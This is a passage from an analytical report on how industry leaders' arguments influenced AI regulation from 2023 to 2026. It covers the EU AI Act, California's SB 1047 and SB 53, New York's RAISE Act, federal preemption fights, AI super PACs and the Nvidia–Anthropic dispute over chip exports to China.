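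In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Their position closely matched Mistral's, and O's connections gave the company unusual access in Paris. But President Macron had wanted European AI champions for years, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Mistral gave these governments a concrete example of what they might lose. Its argument was also an industry leader's narrative, and it competed with the extinction warnings by presenting dependence on American companies as the greater danger.

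The negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December. Under it, all developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the basic documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

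The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so it covered GPT-4 but not the models Mistral had released by then. Biden's order had used the same type of measure six weeks earlier, which may have made the European threshold easier to agree on. Like the order, the Act reflects the warnings in its list of dangers. The Act's preamble mentions weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination and disinformation.

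Mistral and its allies lost the argument over the principle, although they did get the exemptions and the code of practice they wanted. Macron complained afterwards that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. Three days after the deal, Mistral announced that it had raised €385 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, so its investors evidently did not expect the law to put it out of business. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had listened to its case for European independence. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

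### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

The strongest rival explanation for what governments did in 2023 is ChatGPT itself, which showed politicians what AI could do. If ChatGPT alone explained their response, governments should have reacted similarly even where the warnings had little influence. China is close to such a case. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April and final ones in July. They make companies responsible for what their chatbots write and require many of them to register their algorithms, but they contain no compute threshold and don't mention human extinction. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March over privacy and the lack of age checks. Both regulators acted quickly, and both treated the chatbot as a new example of a problem they already handled.

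In July 2017, before there was a product like ChatGPT, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before disaster struck. His warning had little effect. After six months of ChatGPT, a bipartisan group of senators was ready to license AI, though many of them were thinking about jobs and elections rather than extinction.

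The two cases suggest that ChatGPT made governments act and that the warnings influenced which dangers they acted on. The comparison is rough. China's government already censors speech and would have started by regulating content regardless of the extinction warnings. Musk was almost alone among industry leaders in 2017, while in 2023 the heads of three leading labs signed the same one-sentence statement as the field's most famous scientists.

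Because scientists and executives signed the same statement, it is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from industry leaders. Non-profits wrote both the letter and the statement, and Hinton and Bengio would have made news without any chief executive. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei probably added credibility, because a company that asks for regulation seems to speak against its own interest. Durbin's astonishment is evidence of this. The executives also had access that the scientists mostly lacked, as Sunak's meeting shows. A critic could answer that officials would have met the makers of ChatGPT anyway, and that the product influenced them more than the executives' fears did.

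### Verdicts

| | Attention | Design | Justification | Would ChatGPT have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Some, though senators cared more about jobs, elections and the lessons of social media | Licensing reached an outline that never became law; reporting by compute reached the executive order, probably by way of researchers | Little, as officials mostly cited deepfakes and present harms | Yes for the hearings and much of the order, probably not for the reporting rule |
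| London | Strong, especially after 24 May | Changed which dangers an existing taskforce tested for | Sunak quoted the statement for a summit already arranged | Yes for the taskforce, probably not for a summit on catastrophic risk |
| Brussels | Some, in a parliament already drafting rules | Small, mainly in the list of dangers; the systemic-risk tier followed earlier EU law | Clear, when von der Leyen quoted the statement for a law from 2021 | Governments had begun the general-purpose rules before its release |

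The warnings had the most effect in London, where ministers had money and a new body but only a rough idea of how to use them. They had less effect in Washington, where they helped get frontier models included in a presidential order that the next president could cancel by signing another. Brussels changed least because officials already had a draft law and a template for its strictest tier.

Commercial interest explains little of the licensing outline, which was stricter than Altman's proposal. It explains more of the exemptions that Mistral won. Altman's licensing proposal was the most specific request any industry leader made in 2023, but none of the three governments adopted it.

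## Did the argument that regulation would cost America its lead loosen AI law?

American investors and executives made much the same argument against regulation as Mistral, but with China as the rival instead of the United States. Sam Altman later adopted this argument. Two years after proposing a licensing agency to one Senate committee, he told another that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

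### Three premises

The argument depends on three claims all being true: that rules slow companies down, that slower American companies will lose to Chinese ones, and that losing would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.

Some rules slow companies down. Testing takes staff, legal risk makes managers cautious, and start-ups have fewer lawyers than large companies. But the effect depends on the rule. A licence might hold up a model for months, while a company that already has a safety framework loses little by having to publish it. The fifty states could also write conflicting definitions, but that is a reason to have one national law, which could be strict or lenient. Rules might even speed up the use of AI if they increase public trust. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that civil-society groups writing to the White House saw such trust as a precondition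 for widespread adoption.

The second premise is plausible if America's lead is short, because a few months' delay could then matter. However, China regulates its own AI companies, and a shortage of advanced chips holds them back whatever American legislators do. Some rules would also protect the lead. If Aschenbrenner was right about Chinese theft, a law that made American laboratories improve their security would help America stay ahead.

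People who accept the third premise fear that an authoritarian government would gain a military and economic advantage that it could keep. Critics reply that winning a race to build something nobody can control would protect no one, and that fraud and discrimination hurt people whichever country leads.

Together, the premises imply that a rule is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the value of the lead multiplied by how much the rule reduces the chance of keeping it. If the lead is worth $10 trillion, a rule that cuts that chance by one percentage point has an expected cost of $100 billion, while one that cuts it by a hundredth of a point has an expected cost of $1 billion. Industry leaders have said a great deal about the lead's value but rarely estimate the reduction, which matters just as much.

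### Andreessen's essays and California's bill

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 takes the case against delay to an extreme, arguing that slowing AI would cause deaths and that letting people die in this way was a form of murder. Four months earlier, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he had called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. He wanted governments to let companies build as fast as they could.

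The argument had its first big test in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety policy, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harm and that many saw it as a potential blueprint for national legislation.

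Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also campaigned against the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded the start-up World Labs. She argued in an opinion piece that the bill would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024), which also noted that her company had raised $230 million. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

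Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly to meet Anthropic's objections. He dropped a new enforcement division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill by a large majority, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message (California Governor's Office, 2024), Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention China. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could create a false sense of security "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, as quoted by GZERO Media.

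Taken literally, Newsom's objection implies a broader law that also covers small models in risky uses. Most of the companies that opposed SB 1047 did not want one. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that the safeguards mostly meant having a policy, publishing it and following it. Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to his office.

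Newsom clearly listened to the bill's opponents. Before the veto he said publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, and afterwards he appointed Li to help lead a group that would propose new safeguards. But a governor of California has reason to protect the state's largest industry without any prompting, and the competitiveness argument that moved him was more about California's economy than about America's rivalry with China.

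### A new president and Altman's change of mind

Before the 2024 election, the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation. President Trump repealed it on his first day in office, and three days later he ordered officials to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also urged governments to consider whether safety rules requested by large incumbents would benefit the public or the incumbents. Altman's licensing proposal had aroused the same suspicion in 2023.

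Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing that its chairman, Ted Cruz, had called "Winning the AI Race". He said OpenAI would find it hard to comply with fifty different sets of state rules, and he opposed requiring government approval before models are released. His testimony cannot have caused the administration's position, because Vance had stated it three months earlier. In this case Altman moved towards the officials' position. OpenAI also had more competition by then, including from DeepSeek, so delay would have hurt it more than in 2023.

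Other industry leaders had influenced the administration from inside. Andreessen endorsed Trump in July 2024 and helped recruit staff after the election. David Sacks, an investor who had raised money for Trump, became his special adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to work on AI policy at the White House. Once they took office, it became hard to distinguish what industry leaders wanted from what officials already wanted, much as with Eric Schmidt's commission.

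### What the companies asked for and what they got

On 6 February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, in terms that took part of the argument for granted. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes an official who called the exercise a first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance". Tech Brew (2025) noted that the administration had already committed to leading the global race and to sparing businesses unnecessary burdens. The companies framed their proposals to match. OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages, and Google and Anthropic also presented their proposals as matters of national security.

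OpenAI made the most detailed case for preemption, which means overriding state laws with federal ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share expertise with the government and have a single point of contact there. In return, they would get relief from state laws. In a passage that IAPP quoted, OpenAI wrote that a patchwork of rules risked "undermining America's leadership position". It named SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had vetoed the bill almost six months earlier.

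The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a scholarship project at Georgetown University, Dinesh compared it with seven companies' submissions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with submissions from 755 organisations. The table below combines their findings.

| Request | Who made it | What the White House put in the plan |
|---|---|---|
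| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary money; no override |
| Faster permits for data centres and energy | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Granted, with exemptions from environmental review |
| A nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act | Meta | Agencies should explore it |
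| Support for open models | Meta | Granted |
| Stronger federal capacity to test models | Amazon, Anthropic | Granted, including tests of Chinese models |
| Looser export controls on chips or open models | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Refused; stricter enforcement instead |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Several large technology companies | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |

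The refusal on export controls is informative because the same argument about China could support either loosening the controls or keeping them. Google and OpenAI said strict controls would stop American technology from spreading abroad, while officials concerned about national security wanted to keep the technology away from China. The companies had separately gotten part of what they wanted in May, when the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the Biden-era rule they objected to.

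The argument's effect on copyright policy is less clear. Mintz (2025) reported that some companies told the White House that copyright law's fair use exception promotes AI innovation. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who sent comments worried about infringement. Officials omitted copyright from the plan, which avoided a fight and left the courts to decide, but Trump took the companies' side in the speech that launched the plan.

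Officials also added ideas that few commenters had requested. They made "woke AI" a priority, told the communications regulator to look for state AI rules that interfered with its work, and ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations. If companies had dictated the plan, it would probably have contained less about ideology and more about copyright.

### How much the comparison can show

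Dinesh concludes that the companies "successfully advocated" for several provisions and that the similarities are not a coincidence. His main reason is that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider relevant comments. But that duty applies when agencies make binding rules, and IAPP describes the plan as an advisory document without legal force. Officials can also read a comment without acting on it. Dinesh looked for similarities but did not check whether the White House had the same ideas before the comments arrived.

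Biden had already told agencies in January 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centres, so six companies' requests for faster data-centre permitting in March are weak evidence that they influenced the plan. Meta's water permit request is better evidence because it was technical and specific, and Dinesh found both of Meta's permitting proposals in the plan, though the permit was a modest gain. Dinesh also infers that Meta heavily influenced the section on open models, because no other large AI company raised the subject. That inference is weaker, because his sample omits comments from Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI.

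The IAPP analysis is broader and more cautious. It distinguishes ideas that matched common themes in the comments from those that came from the administration, but it does not explain how it coded the submissions. It also pools companies with universities, charities and local governments, so a match with the plan need not indicate industry influence.

Carvão and colleagues used a more systematic method. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to assign each of the 10,068 submissions an author type and two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. In a trial, two models agreed on author type about 99% of the time and on worldview about 85%, though this doesn't show that either model was right. The instructions also listed "compete with China" as typical of accelerationists but told the model to label comments about American leadership in international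 competition as national security hawks. The argument from competitiveness therefore falls into two categories, and the totals can't show how common it was. The study came out in June, before the plan, so it could not test whether the submissions influenced it. It does show that the industry generally preferred light regulation, with Anthropic a notable exception in advocating safety.

Public comments may be a poor place to look for regulatory capture anyway, since a company with allies in the White House has better ways to get its message across. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 potential American regulations. Their results complicate the idea that comments alone let industry control the information regulators receive. The study does not follow what regulators did with that evidence.

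### The fight over state laws

In the plan, the White House could only threaten to withhold money from states, because Congress had just refused to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed such a moratorium as a "learning period" in 2024, before OpenAI's submission.

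In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a compromise with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Senator Chris Murphy later explained the result by saying that people want AI but "want to be protected from abuse" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

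Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders tried again that November to override state AI laws. Congress passed the annual defence bill in December without the override they had hoped to attach, though the bill did include provisions on military uses of AI, as Tech Policy Press recorded.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and concludes that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It therefore states the first two premises. Trump did not weigh the harms that state laws might prevent, and only complained that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false answers.

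The order could not repeal any state law. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and officials to make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money. It also called for a draft federal law that would not override state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and government use of AI. Voters were already angry about child safety and data centres.

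Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI law, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added pressure, but the wish to loosen the 2024 law was older than Trump's order. Polis had asked legislators to revise that law on the day he signed it, and they had already delayed it once.

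In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The suspension applied to laws specifically about developing AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In exchange, Congress would regulate the developers itself. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet but judged it worse than nothing without narrower preemption.

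A frontier developer offered a similar trade that month. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) annotated the company's blueprint for federal regulation and found that it specified preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring dangerous models. The blueprint also stated liability for severe harm only as a principle. One would expect this pattern if commercial interest shaped the blueprint, because preemption would help the company immediately, while the duties would not take effect until someone worked out the details.

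Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a revision that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. By early December Congress had two other serious frontier AI bills before it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observed that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. One of the bills would require approval before release, which Altman had called disastrous 19 months earlier. The same piece described mandatory approval as in effect the Trump administration's current approach.

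### The laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after his veto. Wiener had rewritten the pending bill to match a June 2025 report by the group that Li helped lead, which recommended more transparency. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June as well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, shortly after Trump's order, once legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

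| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Publish a safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Not required |
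| Largest fine | A share of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which answers the objection about start-ups. New York legislators originally voted for fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They dropped both in negotiations with Hochul. In both states, legislators kept the duty to disclose but gave up most of the power to stop a dangerous release.

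Companies objected much less to these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead of separate state rules, and after he signed the bill, it welcomed the law as a route towards a common national approach. Meta called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states regulating model development. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of the RAISE Act while asking for a federal standard.

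The frontier companies had good reason to be calm, since most of them already published safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring such frameworks, even though the federal government had been fighting state regulation. The competitiveness argument could still have kept legislators from asking for more than such frameworks. The comparison with SB 1047 supports that view, since the same senator and governor agreed on a law once it left out the provisions that industry had fought hardest.

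### A president, a super PAC and angry voters

Trump's election explains the end of Biden's order and much of the Action Plan. It can't explain the veto of SB 1047, because Newsom is a Democrat and acted while Biden was still president. Republican control of Washington did not produce preemption either, and Republican senators helped defeat it.

Money might explain more. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel the choice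 was between the United States and China controlling the technology.

Leading the Future could not have caused the veto, the Action Plan or the first vote on the moratorium, because all three came earlier. It might have influenced later decisions by frightening legislators. Its first target was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supported him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

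AI groups did worse in the autumn. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent an estimated $4 million to $5 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side favoured by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the $250 million came from the crypto industry, so the total is weak evidence about AI alone. AI groups also backed candidates with different views on regulation. White also warns against relying on the industries' own win rates, because the groups give small sums to near-certain winners. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Altman said that month that AI money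 in politics was clearly not working.

Public hostility to AI better explains why preemption kept failing. Only 32% of Americans felt confident about AI in a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, Weigel reported. He also found Trump supporters who opposed the industry over jobs, children and states' rights. A year later, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win Congress. According to the AI Now Institute, Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, thinks that fear of AI made it untenable for chief executives to oppose all regulation, so they tried to direct it instead.

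Hostility alone doesn't explain why legislators wrote laws about frontier models, when most angry voters were thinking about electricity bills, jobs or their children. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack, helps explain it. Bullock observes that Trump officials took national security risks from AI much more seriously after the announcement. Once officials believed that a model could endanger the country, they could no longer treat safety rules simply as a handicap in the race with China.

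Supporters of regulation have also used the argument, so its use is a poor guide to which policy will win. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, praised the FRONTIER Act for protecting Americans while "preserving America's leadership in AI", according to Capitol Releases.

### Verdict

The argument affected the design of AI law most in the states. It helped opponents defeat California's SB 1047, and legislators then wrote narrower laws that required developers to disclose what they were doing but gave officials little power to stop them. Commercial interest and Newsom's concern for the state's economy also favored looser rules, so the argument was probably one cause among several.

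In Washington, the argument served mainly to justify loosening AI policy, which Trump had promised to do before most of the executives testified or sent comments. His officials defended that choice by citing the race with China. They granted the companies' requests that suited their own plans but refused those on export controls. There is no evidence in the record that Altman's 2025 testimony had an effect separate from the officials' existing plans.

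The argument drew attention to state AI laws but did not produce the federal override its supporters wanted. Congress refused to pass one in July 2025 and again that December, and by December 2026 the leading bills would have let stronger state laws stand.

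## Who won when industry leaders disagreed in public about selling chips to China?

Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to loosen export controls, but it did not. Yet nine days before the White House published the plan, Nvidia announced that it would soon resume selling AI chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that such sales were good for the United States, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to stop them. Both men cited the race with China, and from January 2025 the same president decided on export controls, so it is easier to compare what each achieved.

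### Two ways to win

Huang made his full argument to investors in May 2025, in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). He said China has half of the world's AI researchers and will build AI with or without American chips. In his view, the important question is which "stack" (the chips and the software that runs on them) developers use. He argued that if Washington keeps Nvidia out, Chinese chipmakers will get a protected home market and become stronger competitors abroad. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that a week earlier he had called the controls "a failure" that gave Chinese companies the energy and government support to speed up.

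People who did not sell chips had made similar arguments. In January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that Chinese engineers were learning to use computing power more efficiently because chips were scarce. But China had been subsidising its own chip industry since 2014, so it would probably have looked for substitutes even without export controls.

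Huang had a clear commercial interest in selling to China. The country provided 12.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter the company reported that May, according to Calcalist. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in Chinese sales the following quarter, and it thought the market would grow to nearly $50 billion.

Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei argued for stricter controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek's efficiency did not change this, he argued, because developers put any savings into training better models. He thought China might smuggle in tens of thousands of chips but not millions, and that its own chips would not be competitive soon. Well-enforced controls would therefore determine whether China had such AI at the same time as the United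 States. He feared that if it did, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. Otherwise, even a temporary American lead might last, because AI can help build better AI.

Anthropic would also benefit from controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei had something to lose by arguing for them, because Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months after that agreement, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

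The main factual disagreement was over how quickly Chinese factories could replace Nvidia's chips. The administration's estimate supported Amodei's position. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). Press reports put the price of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, at $12,000 to $15,000. At that price, the $8 billion of sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter would amount to more than half a million chips, a gap Huawei could not have filled quickly. Huang may still prove right over ten years, because controls can delay China's AI and strengthen its chipmakers at the same time.

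### Four years of decisions

| Date | Decision | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Biden's officials bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | Amodei |
| 17 October 2023 | They tighten the limits, which stops sales of a slower chip Nvidia had made for China | Amodei |
| 13 January 2025 | They announce the "diffusion rule", which limits chip sales to most of the world | Amodei |
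| 9 April 2025 | Trump's officials require a licence for the H20, which stops its sale | Amodei |
| 13 May 2025 | They announce that they will not enforce the diffusion rule | Huang |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says they have promised licences for the H20 | Huang |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales | Huang, at a price |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, with 25% for the government | Huang, at a price |
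| 16 November 2026 | His officials restrict remote use of chips and exports to five more countries | Amodei |

The first controls came before either man's campaign. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by citing China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military.

Under the diffusion rule, 18 allies could buy chips freely, while most other countries faced caps. Nvidia immediately called the rule "misguided" and praised the first Trump administration. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons for dropping the rule, which were that it would stifle innovation and that it downgraded dozens of countries to a second tier. Nvidia had made the first complaint and Microsoft the second, so officials could have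 been following other industry leaders besides Huang.

The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 the Commerce Department limited H200 sales to China to half the number sold in the United States and required outside testing. Trump still refused to let China have Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

The November 2026 rule targets ways around the controls. A supplier needs a licence for any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

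### "Addicted to the American technology stack"

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, changed his position in six months. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us". On 15 July, he told CNBC that Washington wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Newsio, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia’s ‘4th best’*, 2025). He said America should stay one step ahead of what China could build so that China would keep buying American chips.

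The vocabulary alone is weak evidence that Lutnick took this from Huang. "Stack" is ordinary industry jargon, and the general idea was already official policy under Biden. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for the world's AI to run "on American rails", and used that aim to justify the diffusion rule that Nvidia opposed. But Biden's officials wanted other countries to use American technology while keeping the most advanced chips out of China. Huang wanted China's developers to use it too, and Lutnick repeated this more distinctive version.

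Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also used Huang's premise. He said in July that Huawei and others already had "an equivalent chip", a remark that House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) found hard to reconcile with the reasons for the April restriction. The remark also doesn't account for Kessler's June estimate, since even an equal chip is no substitute if Huawei can make only a few. Ignoring that estimate is probably more typical of officials defending a decision than of officials persuaded by the evidence.

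Lutnick's candour also backfired. China's leaders found his remarks insulting and pressed companies to stop ordering the H20, according to a Financial Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. By October Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). The H200 did no better at first. In May 2026 Nvidia still had no revenue from the H200 sales to China that Trump had approved, and Trump said that Xi Jinping had blocked them, according to Business Chief's *NVIDIA Q1 2026 Revenue Exceeds Expectations Amid AI Boom*. Huang had assumed that Chinese developers would stay with American chips if Washington let them, and had not allowed for Beijing stopping them.

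### Magnets, money and dinner

In the same CNBC interview, Lutnick gave trade talks over rare-earth magnets as another reason for the reversal. China had restricted exports of the magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the two governments had negotiated over them in Geneva in May and in London in June. "We told them that we would start to resell them," he said of the H20s, as quoted in NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). If American negotiators made that promise in London, Huang's meeting with Trump on 10 July could not have led to it.

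Lutnick had a motive to say this, because a concession in a trade deal sounds better than a favour to a rich company. But comparing April with July supports him. Huang already had access to the president in April, when he dined at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club days before the government restricted the H20, and Nvidia had been attacking export controls since January. The magnet shortage was new. The comparison is imperfect because Huang argued his case more loudly in May and joined Trump on a tour of the Gulf that month. The H200 decision also followed a trade truce, which Trump and Xi had agreed in late October.

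Revenue for the Treasury explains less of the decision to allow sales. Trump demanded a share weeks after his officials had promised the H20 licences, and 15% of $8 billion in sales a quarter would have been $1.2 billion, a small sum for the federal government. The prospect of a 25% share may have made the decision to allow H200 sales easier to defend.

Personal access to Trump clearly helped Huang. Trump said he had asked for 20% of the H20 revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%, which is unusually direct evidence that a chief executive changed the terms of a measure. Huang attacked the controls but not the president. "The president has a plan," he told investors in May 2025, adding that he trusted Trump, according to CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs*. Trump also had a stake in Nvidia, which grew to as much as $62 million before Huang briefly left his post in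 November 2026, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Amodei had no comparable relationship with Trump. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

### Congress and the smuggled chips

Members of both parties objected to the H20 reversal within two weeks. John Moolenaar, the select committee's Republican chairman, wrote that Washington should compare the H20 with the chips China could make in quantity, not with better American ones. He proposed a limit slightly above China's own capability, which sounds much like Lutnick's "one step ahead", but the two men disagreed about how far China had advanced. Senator Slotkin's office (2025) likened the sale to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. These arguments resemble Amodei's, but Moolenaar cited his committee's own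 investigation of DeepSeek and a think tank's report, and hawks in Congress had supported controls long before Amodei wrote about them.

Smuggling hurt Huang more than these letters did. In spring 2025 Anthropic said smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them with live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed this as "tall tales". In November 2026 Huang briefly resigned over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia reinstated Huang before the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 3 December.

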